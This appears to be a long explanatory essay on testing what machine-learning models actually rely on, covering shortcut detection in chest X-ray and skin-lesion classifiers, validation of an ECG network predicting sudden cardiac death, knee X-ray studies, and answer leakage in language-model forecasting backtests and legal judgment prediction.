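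Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, then probed it for race. The probe's AUROC was 0.64 on images from the original hospital and 0.62 on images from elsewhere, far below that of networks trained to recognise race. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that a disease model encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. The network trained on photographs can't have learned about race in order to diagnose disease, so some of what a probe finds is probably a by-product of processing the image.

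Kim and colleagues measured encoding and use separately. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital through six general-purpose image networks. For each of 24 patient attributes, they removed the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier on what remained and measured how much worse it detected ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

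| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers hardly used sex, although it was the easiest attribute to read. They used heart failure most, but that does not make it a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect, so removing information about it also removes real signs of the findings. Matching patients on a consequence of their disease causes the same problem.

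The classifiers relied most on the attributes most closely associated with the findings in the hospital's data. This association explained about half the variation in how much the classifiers used each attribute, and how strongly they encoded the attribute explained very little more. An overseer can calculate these associations from patient records before examining the model, then inspect the strongest ones first.

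The experiment's main weakness is that it removed only linear traces. Afterwards, a more flexible probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When the researchers also removed nonlinear traces of five attributes, sex and race still mattered least. But they did not retrain the networks themselves to detect disease, and doing so might change what a model uses.

A model can also make unequal errors without using race. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.071, and removing race reduced it only to 0.070. When Sutariya and Petersen masked everything except the lungs and the area around them, the probe's AUROC for race on images from elsewhere fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average difference in diagnostic performance between racial groups stayed at about 0.08.

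MIT News (2024), however, describes a study in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. Strong encoding of demographics is therefore a reasonable warning sign. But those models may have differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that weaker encoding would reduce the gaps.

### Vary the encoding and watch the errors

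A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called ShorT.

1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts an attribute, such as age.
2. Train many versions. In some, training rewards the shared part of the network for making age easy to predict. In others, it penalises this.
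3. Probe each version to measure how strongly it encodes age.
4. Measure how much its error rates vary with patients' age.
5. Check whether the versions that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They then repeated the test on data in which they had exaggerated or removed the age difference between patients with and without the condition. They also tested a model that identifies acne in photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more uneven errors.

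| Condition and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, exaggerated age difference | 11 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, ages balanced | close to 0 | –0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The experiment also shows why a probe alone is not enough to tell what a model is using. The researchers compared models from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on the exaggerated data. The exaggerated data also raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90, so an overseer who looked only at the overall score would have preferred the less fair models.

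In another test, models for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut (correlation 0.47). Some versions were just as accurate as the original model, with errors spread more evenly across groups, so the shortcut was not improving accuracy.

The acne models were less sensitive in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause. That seems too strong, because the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The two results fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, but they are too similar to justify opposite conclusions.

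ShorT requires a record of the attribute for each patient and access to the training process, so an overseer can't apply it to a finished commercial product. It shows whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut but doesn't measure how much a particular model depends on one. Because it relies on differences in error between groups, it could also miss a shortcut that affects all groups equally.

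### Combine several detectors

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. The 13 methods it tests need only a model's embeddings and the patients' labels and attributes, so an overseer can use them without access to the rest of the model.

The researchers' most useful contribution is to test the detectors on random numbers that contain no shortcut. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree eliminated these false alarms but also missed weak shortcuts. Only five detectors responded to the weakest signal the researchers planted, and no more than eight responded to the strongest.

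The results were less clear on real chest X-rays. In one dataset, six to eight of the 13 detectors indicated that the embeddings encoded sex, or three to five of ten after excluding the three that respond to noise. In a second dataset, only two of those ten detected race.

The toolkit's linear probes detected sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues infer that the embeddings encode race in a more complex form, but Kim and colleagues' linear probes detected race with an AUROC of 0.83 on X-rays from one of the same datasets. The toolkit's probes more likely missed race because the tests used only 1,500 to 2,000 images per dataset, or because the researchers grouped all non-white patients together in the shared dataset. A probe that finds nothing may be too weak, so an overseer should first check that it can detect a planted signal of similar size.

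Cajas and colleagues note that detecting an attribute doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The toolkit can help an overseer choose which attributes to investigate, but testing whether the model uses them requires a further experiment such as ShorT.

### Generate images that change the answer

Probes require the overseer to name an attribute in advance, but generated images can suggest one nobody had thought of. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used such images to examine five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from conditions that look like it.

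One study used a generative model to alter pictures of skin until the classifier changed its answer, while keeping the rest of each picture similar. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences. Some were features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture.

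A heat map would be unlikely to reveal colour balance, because it affects every pixel, but a dermatologist can see at once that one version is redder than the other. Comparing generated versions would not help with signals people can't see, such as whatever reveals race in an X-ray. It also depends on the generator, which may change two features together because they usually occur together in its training data, even if the classifier uses only one. The same risk arises with other generated data, such as heartbeats.

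The overseer should therefore treat a feature the dermatologists name as a new suspicion to test. Colour balance is easy to test. The overseer can adjust the colours of real photographs, leave everything else unchanged, and see how often the classifier's output changes.

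## Confirm that a new signal is a discovery

Generated examples also helped reveal what may be a discovery, a warning sign of sudden cardiac death that cardiologists had never described in over a century of reading electrocardiograms (ECGs). The evidence comes from a series of tests, each of which rules out some of the ways a model can go wrong.

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 Americans a year. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the heart rhythms that cause it. Doctors decide who needs one mainly by the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* explains that many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the scan, while most defibrillators implanted because of a low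 result never fire.

In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer's team published a neural network in *Nature* that uses a 10-second ECG to estimate the risk of sudden cardiac death within a year. They trained and tested it on more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs. Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.872 and compares the network's high-risk group with the patients doctors would normally worry about.

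| | High risk according to the network | Reduced LVEF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Swedish sample | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sudden cardiac deaths per year | 7.0% | 4.6% |

Only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had a known reduced LVEF, but many patients never had the ultrasound test that measures it, so the test didn't necessarily miss the other 86%. The *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies, shows that 78% of the ECGs in an earlier test set had no LVEF on record. Patients with a normal LVEF allow a better comparison, and among them the network still found a group with a 6.4% annual rate of sudden death.

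Both reviewers asked for measures besides the AUROC because sudden death is rare, and the researchers added several. In the revised manuscript, the network's high-risk group contained 20% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death within a year, compared with 18% for reduced LVEF. The network therefore did somewhat better than the standard test, but both missed about four-fifths of these cases.

### Death certificates as the label

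The label came from death certificates, which exist for everyone who dies, so it largely avoids the problem of outcomes that are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Information from the future is also unlikely to explain the result, because the only input is a tracing made before the death. Three-quarters of the ECGs from patients who died suddenly were recorded at least 95 days before the end of follow-up, so few can have been recordings of a dying heart.

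The researchers excluded patients who already had a defibrillator from the data they used to train the network and measure its accuracy. The devices could have saved people with dangerous ECGs, and if those patients had been included, the network could have learned that such ECGs were safe, just as intensive care made asthma look protective in patients with pneumonia.

Death certificates record the fact of death more reliably than its cause. *The reinvention of medicine with AI* acknowledges that the certificates can include sudden deaths that did not involve a dangerous heart rhythm, which a defibrillator could not have prevented. A doctor who knows that a patient had heart disease may also be more likely to record a cardiac cause.

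The dataset is large but includes few sudden deaths. The revised manuscript's Swedish test data included 538 ECGs from people who died suddenly, but these came from only 112 people, and several ECGs from one person are not independent evidence.

### Data kept sealed until the model was final

Researchers who repeatedly check their model against the same held-back patients can end up fitting it to those patients. They might try 20 designs and keep the one that happens to score best. To prevent this, Obermeyer's team divided the Swedish data into three parts.

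1. They trained the first version on 30% of the patients.
2. They produced the results in the submitted paper on another 30%.
3. They left the remaining 40% untouched.

They told the journal's editors that if the paper progressed, they would retrain the network in exactly the same way on the first 60%, freeze it, and then open the sealed data. They also accepted that the editors might change their minds if the results were worse.

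The results were better on the sealed data. The AUROC rose from 0.837 in the earlier version to 0.872, and the high-risk group's annual rate of sudden death rose from 6.1% to 7.0%. Doubling the training data may explain the improvement.

Sealed data rule out overfitting through the researchers' own choices. But the sealed patients came from the same Swedish region as the others, so testing on them could not reveal a shortcut any more than testing on an ordinary held-out set could.

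### Deaths the model should not predict

A negative control outcome is one that a model should not predict if it has learned what its developers claim. Here the developers claimed that the network detects a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. If it had only learned to recognise very ill patients, or patients whose doctors were worried, it should predict other kinds of cardiac arrest about as well.

The researchers tested this with a Taiwanese hospital registry in which case reviews had established the cause of each cardiac arrest. In the submitted version, the network's AUROC was 0.77 for arrests caused by a dangerous rhythm and 0.59 for other arrests, each compared with patients who had no arrest. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the network did not learn only doctors' general suspicion of illness, but the test would not detect a network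 that had learned their specific suspicion of a rhythm problem.

The researchers described 0.59 as approaching random guessing, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.66, so some ability to predict the other arrests remained. Figures from an earlier Swedish analysis, presented in Obermeyer and Gossen's slides, are stronger evidence of this. The following rates, adjusted for age and sex, are for patients without a defibrillator.

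| Deaths per year | Not high risk | High risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac death | 0.4% | 5.9% | 13 |
| All other causes | 4.6% | 22.9% | 5 |

The high-risk patients were five times as likely as the others to die of causes other than sudden cardiac death, and these causes accounted for most of their deaths. The network therefore seems to detect general illness as well as a more specific risk. The Taiwanese test may have partly hidden this because its comparison group came from emergency patients, many of whom were presumably ill too.

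One reviewer raised the related concern that the network might be finding deaths that no defibrillator could prevent, because sudden deaths increased faster than recorded dangerous rhythms among the Swedish patients with the highest predicted risk. The researchers replied that these patients may die before anyone records the rhythm. In their simulation, a drop of about 10% in testing among the riskiest tenth of patients could produce the same pattern. This makes their explanation possible but doesn't show that it is right. They added both explanations to the paper.

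### Different outcomes in the US and Taiwan

The researchers also tested the network in two other countries without retraining it there. Each dataset recorded a different outcome.

| Country | Outcome | How it enters the data | AUROC, revised manuscript | AUROC, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death | Death certificate | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| US | Dangerous heart rhythm | Someone monitors the heart at the right time | 0.792 | 0.822 |
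| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest caused by a dangerous rhythm | Case review | 0.769 | 0.767 |

In the American data, 29.1% of the ECGs that the model rated in the riskiest 2.2% were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs. Neither a quirk in how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates nor a mark left by one Swedish ECG machine could produce these results.

One reviewer suggested moving these tests to the supplement or dropping them, because the populations and outcomes differed so much from the Swedish ones. The researchers added warnings but kept the tests in the main paper. They argued that every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws, so a network that does well on several is more credible than one that does well on only one. This is reasonable if the definitions have different flaws. But because the definitions differ, the AUROCs in the table can't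 show whether the network works better in one country than another.

The same reviewer asked why the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the US than in Sweden, where the AUROC for that outcome was only 0.743. The researchers answered that predicted risks vary much more among the American patients, which makes those patients easier to rank, and that American hospitals have a financial incentive to test for and record these rhythms.

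A less favourable explanation is that American doctors monitor the patients they are most worried about. The label would then partly reflect their worry, and a network that had learned to detect that worry would score well. The researchers tried to compare how often doctors in each country used monitors, but found records of a portable monitor for only a handful of Swedish patients.

The other reviewer pointed out that the submitted version called the top 1.8% of patients in each country high-risk, which a hospital can't do without knowing its own distribution of scores. When the researchers applied the Swedish risk threshold to the American data instead, 22.6% of the ECGs counted as high-risk, and about 11% of these preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year. The model's ranking transferred well, but a hospital that adopted the threshold unchanged could have far more patients to follow up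 than it expected.

### From generated heartbeats to a measurable feature

To find out what the network was using, the researchers trained a second, generative network, which altered a real low-risk patient's ECG step by step until the first network rated it high-risk. Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed. One they did not know was a slurring at the end of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat. In high-risk heartbeats, the signal tapers off there instead of dropping sharply. The slurring appeared in aVL, one of the 12 leads, or electrical views of the heart, that a standard ECG records.

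A reviewer was surprised that a single lead mattered so much and asked whether the finding was consistent. The researchers replied that aVL had shown the most visible change in several runs. They then trained 12 new networks, each on one lead. These scored between 0.78 and 0.82, with aVL at 0.79. Using all the leads gave a score of 0.84. People can see the change most easily in aVL, but that lead is no more informative than the others.

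The generator could have produced the slurring as a side effect of another change, so the researchers measured it in real ECGs. They calculated how much the voltage changes from one reading to the next (the first difference) and how much that change varies (the second difference). Both are smaller in a slurred wave. In lead aVL, each measure predicted sudden death with an AUROC of 0.58.

This is well below the network's 0.84, but it is important evidence because it doesn't depend on the network. Anyone can calculate the two features from an ordinary ECG and test them on other patients. The researchers have not released the trained network, citing uncertainty about how European privacy law applies, and offered the hand-measured features as a partial substitute. But even if other teams confirm the slurring, most of the network's performance will still need an explanation.

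The reviewer also asked whether the slurring was just a sign of left anterior fascicular block, a known fault in electrical conduction that tilts the heart's electrical axis. When the researchers put the features and the tilt into the same statistical model, the first difference in aVL predicted sudden death about as strongly as the tilt did, and independently of it. The second difference added a clear signal for recorded dangerous rhythms but not for sudden death.

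Slurring could also be an artefact of how the ECG was recorded. ECG machines have filters that remove electrical noise, and these can smooth sharp edges in the tracing. If staff use stronger filters when they record very ill patients, slurring could predict death without reflecting anything in the heart. The tests in other countries would not rule this out if hospitals there do the same. A simple check would be to compare patients recorded with identical filter settings.

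### What remains uncertain

The Swedish data include only people for whom a clinician wanted an ECG. The network receives the tracing and not the order, but the tracing might still reveal some of the circumstances, such as whether staff recorded it in an emergency. Patients who died suddenly also had more ECGs on average than the others (4.1 against 3.2), which suggests that doctors were already paying them more attention. A process-only baseline that used the number of ECGs, the ward and the hour would help to measure this, but the reviewers did not ask for one.

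The proposed explanation is that fine scarring in the heart muscle, called fibrosis, scatters the electrical signal and also makes dangerous rhythms more likely. A third of the MRI scans available for high-risk patients showed mild, diffuse scarring, which the researchers did not find in low-risk patients. But patients get a heart MRI only if a doctor orders it, so those with scans may not be typical. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that biopsies have not confirmed it.

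No trial has yet tested whether acting on the network's predictions saves lives. High-risk patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die of sudden cardiac death than the researchers expected. A reviewer noticed that in other patients, defibrillators seemed to raise the risk of sudden death while lowering that of death overall. The researchers explained that doctors give the devices to patients who seem likely to die suddenly. They added that the same method, applied to patients with reduced LVEF, gives a benefit close to the one found in randomised trials.

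The earlier figures in the slides are a reason for more caution. Among high-risk patients with defibrillators, the expected rate of sudden death was 6.4% a year, yet deaths from all causes were 13.7 percentage points lower than expected. A defibrillator prevents only deaths from dangerous heart rhythms. Preventing every expected sudden death would explain less than half of that reduction, unless death certificates miss many such deaths. More likely, doctors tend not to implant defibrillators in people who are dying of something else.

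Obermeyer and Gossen describe a planned study in which researchers would run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the US and Taiwan, choose high-risk patients at random along with some low-risk ones, and give them all a wearable monitor for two to four weeks. This would remove one major uncertainty, because heart rhythm recordings would no longer depend on whether a doctor suspected a problem. Showing that defibrillators help these patients would still require a randomised trial.

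Obermeyer suggests using the network's score to choose patients for further tests, and does not recommend implanting a defibrillator because of the score alone. Choosing patients for tests requires much less certainty about what the network has learned, because a false alarm leads to an ultrasound scan rather than an operation.

### Knee pain and beer

Two studies of knee X-rays show why a prediction alone can't establish that the signal comes from the patient's body. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The cause could be damage that the radiologists' grading system misses, or something outside the knee, such as stress.

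Researchers trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people with or at risk of knee arthritis. Because the label was reported pain, the network could learn about damage that radiologists overlook. Among 1,295 new patients, average pain differed by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale between Black patients and the others. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this difference by 9%, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee.

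Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Healthcare in Europe reports that these images also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the networks predicted this with moderate accuracy and that the accompanying heat maps were spurious. If the reasoning in the slides were sound, this result would imply that a dislike of beer is located in the knee.

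Dartmouth Health, where Hill and Schilling work, says that the networks relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Removing these helped only slightly, because the networks learned other patterns. One network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the signal may also have come from the body, since an X-ray can reveal a person's sex or build, and both may be related to what people drink.

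The pain study is more convincing because its researchers tested several of these explanations. The network's prediction was still strongly associated with pain after they adjusted for race, income, education, body mass index and the clinic where the patient enrolled. They also trained the network on data from four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. It still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, but on average it explained 31% of the racial gap instead of 43%.

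The study is therefore evidence that radiologists' grades miss some painful damage, though exactly how much is uncertain. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used, so nobody can yet look for those features in other patients the way they can look for the slurred wave.

Beer drinking could serve as a negative control outcome for other work on these X-rays. Researchers would train the same type of network on the same images to predict both pain and beer drinking, then adjust both results for age, sex and weight. If the images still predicted beer drinking as well as they predicted pain, the pain result would be much less convincing.

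### Teach the signal to people

If experts can learn what a model has found, they can apply it without the model, notice when it fails and compare it with what they already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts could learn from AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

They looked for concepts in the lists of numbers that AlphaZero computes for each chess position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction *v* in those numbers that separated the two:

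$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Here *z*⁺ stands for the numbers along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one. Minimising the size of *v* makes most of its entries zero, which keeps the concept simple.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it improved on new examples more than it did after training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

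In the final experiment, four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each improved, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players might have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. One concept, valuing space on the board above captured pieces, did not seem to transfer at all. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one example before the lesson missed it in another afterwards.

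An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. In chess, agreement is a fairly safe substitute for being right, because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. A medical model has no such record, and artefacts can be very easy to teach. A doctor could learn in a minute that a ruler next to a mole suggests cancer, or that a portable X-ray machine suggests pneumonia, and would then agree with the model more often while making the same mistake.

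A teaching experiment with the ECG network should therefore compare cardiologists' predictions with what happened to the patients. One group would study examples of the slurred wave, while another spent the same time on ordinary ECGs. Both would then rate new ECGs from a country that had supplied none of the examples. If the first group predicted sudden deaths better, that would be evidence that the slurring is a useful sign people can recognise. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a signal spread faintly over 12 leads could be real but too subtle for anyone to learn.

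## Apply the checks to language models and AI agents

A language model learns from much of what people have written, including news reports about events that researchers may later ask it to predict. Most tests of forecasting skill are backtests, in which the model answers questions about a past period as if it didn't know what came next. A backtest gives results immediately, while a test on future events can take months. But a backtest is valid only if the questions, the search results and the model's training data don't reveal the answers.

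### How a backtest gives away the answers

Suppose that in early 2024 researchers collect forecasting questions whose answers are already known, including whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036, so the question can be in the test only if the answer is "yes". A forecaster who knows when the researchers made the test can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

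Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They acknowledge that this estimate is subjective.

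Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers try to limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. Page dates are unreliable, partly because websites update old pages without changing the date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages dated between January and September 2024, returned one that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

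A search can leak information about later events even if every page is dated correctly, because a search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after November 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Discarding pages that mention later events would not solve this problem.

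A model's training is another source of leaks. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but only as guidance for users. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit. It is safer to use only questions whose answers emerged after the model's release.

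Finally, a model can copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people may have been betting on the answer for months. A model that finds the market price can match the crowd by repeating that price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

A forecaster can also do well by luck, because one event may decide many questions. In a test about American politics in 2025, a model that is certain one candidate will win the 2024 election has roughly an even chance of an excellent score. If many models enter, the winner may just have guessed the election correctly. Testing over several separate periods makes such luck less likely.

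Paleka and colleagues show that published results are hard to trust without checking for these problems, though they do not prove that any of them inflated a particular result.

### Measure the leakage and adjust the score

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, researchers conclude that it memorised some answers.

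*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model has a legitimate advantage on these questions because its information is more up to date for the period just after its cutoff than for later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions researchers use.

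Researchers can use a second model to separate the effect of seeing the answers in training from legitimate changes in accuracy over time. This works if the second model's training data contained none of the answers and legitimate causes change both models' accuracy over time in the same way. The invented figures below use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

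| | Error before the tested model's cutoff | Error after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The control's error rises by 0.03 without any leakage, so the remaining 0.02 of the tested model's increase is the estimated leakage. Adding that 0.02 to the tested model's error before the cutoff gives an adjusted score of 0.17. A poorly chosen control can make leakage appear where there is none. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests, the estimated leakage was not significant with a better-matched control, but it rose to 0.055 when the control was the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

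The other method is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because memorised answers stop at that date while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. But this method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and extending the estimate to the whole backtest requires further assumptions.

Even a faint memory of the answer can greatly improve a score. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the true outcome, it removes this share of the error:

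$$1-(1-w)^2=w(2-w)$$

Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives 40% to an event that then happens. Its squared error is 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Leakage therefore reduces error most on questions where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong, which are also the questions where a model would seem most impressive.

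To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Training on 64 documents that included the outcome lowered the average error by 0.063. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy trained on outcomes and 0.012 for the other.

However, the average benefit per question was only 0.024, less than half the jump. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the model towards "no" in general and worsened its forecasts after the cutoff. Subtracting the whole jump from this model's performance would have overcorrected.

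Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four commercial and open models. None had a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other developers. But GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the answers existed. That is large on this scale, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions. The tests could reliably detect only leakage of roughly 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so the negative results don't prove that the backtests were clean.

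### Ask questions that have no answer yet

When a model is tested on events that have not happened yet, the outcomes cannot leak to it through training, search or the choice of questions. On such questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals.

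| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | –11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | –8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | –17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | –20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | –1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | –0.3 |

The score compares how much probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of –20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At –0.3, the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so neither copying the professionals nor picking lucky winners explains the close result.

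Only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots scored –12.1 in the summer, and professionals took the top four individual places. The ranking differs between contests, though. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the Metaculus Cup in late August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

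ForecastBench, another test on unresolved questions, compares AI with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

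A model can copy human forecasts even on unresolved questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
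| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The price is a process-only baseline. The baseline models did hardly better than answering 50% every time without the price, and although they appeared competent with it, they were less accurate than the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests.

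Before that correction, both Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Dominus argues that neither result needs the correction because others had already singled out both forecasters. The argument is unconvincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its score on largely the same questions. The superforecasters' score has a different weakness, since it rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

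A system that relies on market prices can still be useful, just as a model that picks up on clinicians' suspicions can. But the system's score is little evidence of how well it would do on a question that nobody has bet on. To measure that, an overseer would need to test it on unresolved questions that have no market, or withhold the market price and block the system from searching for it.

### Court judgments written after the decision

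Text can also reveal an outcome to a model that has never encountered the case. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, such as claims of unfair dismissal. Their models predicted whether each claimant won, lost or had some other outcome. The inputs were a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the tribunal's published judgment. Judges write these judgments after reaching a decision, so even a summary that leaves out the result may contain a phrase that hints at it, such as "claimant failed to".

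The researchers used a language model to search 5,000 three-word phrases for any that might reveal the outcome. The language model selected 200, or 4%. They then tested how much one of their best models depended on those phrases. They scored it using macro-F1, which combines the share of each outcome's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are right, and gives the three outcomes equal weight.

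| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Two legal experts with the same summaries | about 0.51 |
| Model trained on all phrases | 0.623 |
| Model trained on only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| Model trained on all phrases, with the 200 removed from the test cases | 0.609 |
| Model trained and tested without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |

A model given only the suspect phrases beat the experts, so the fact that the full model also beat them isn't evidence that it can predict a case's outcome before the decision. But the full model performed almost as well when it was retrained without those phrases, and Watson and colleagues conclude that useful legal information remains in the text.

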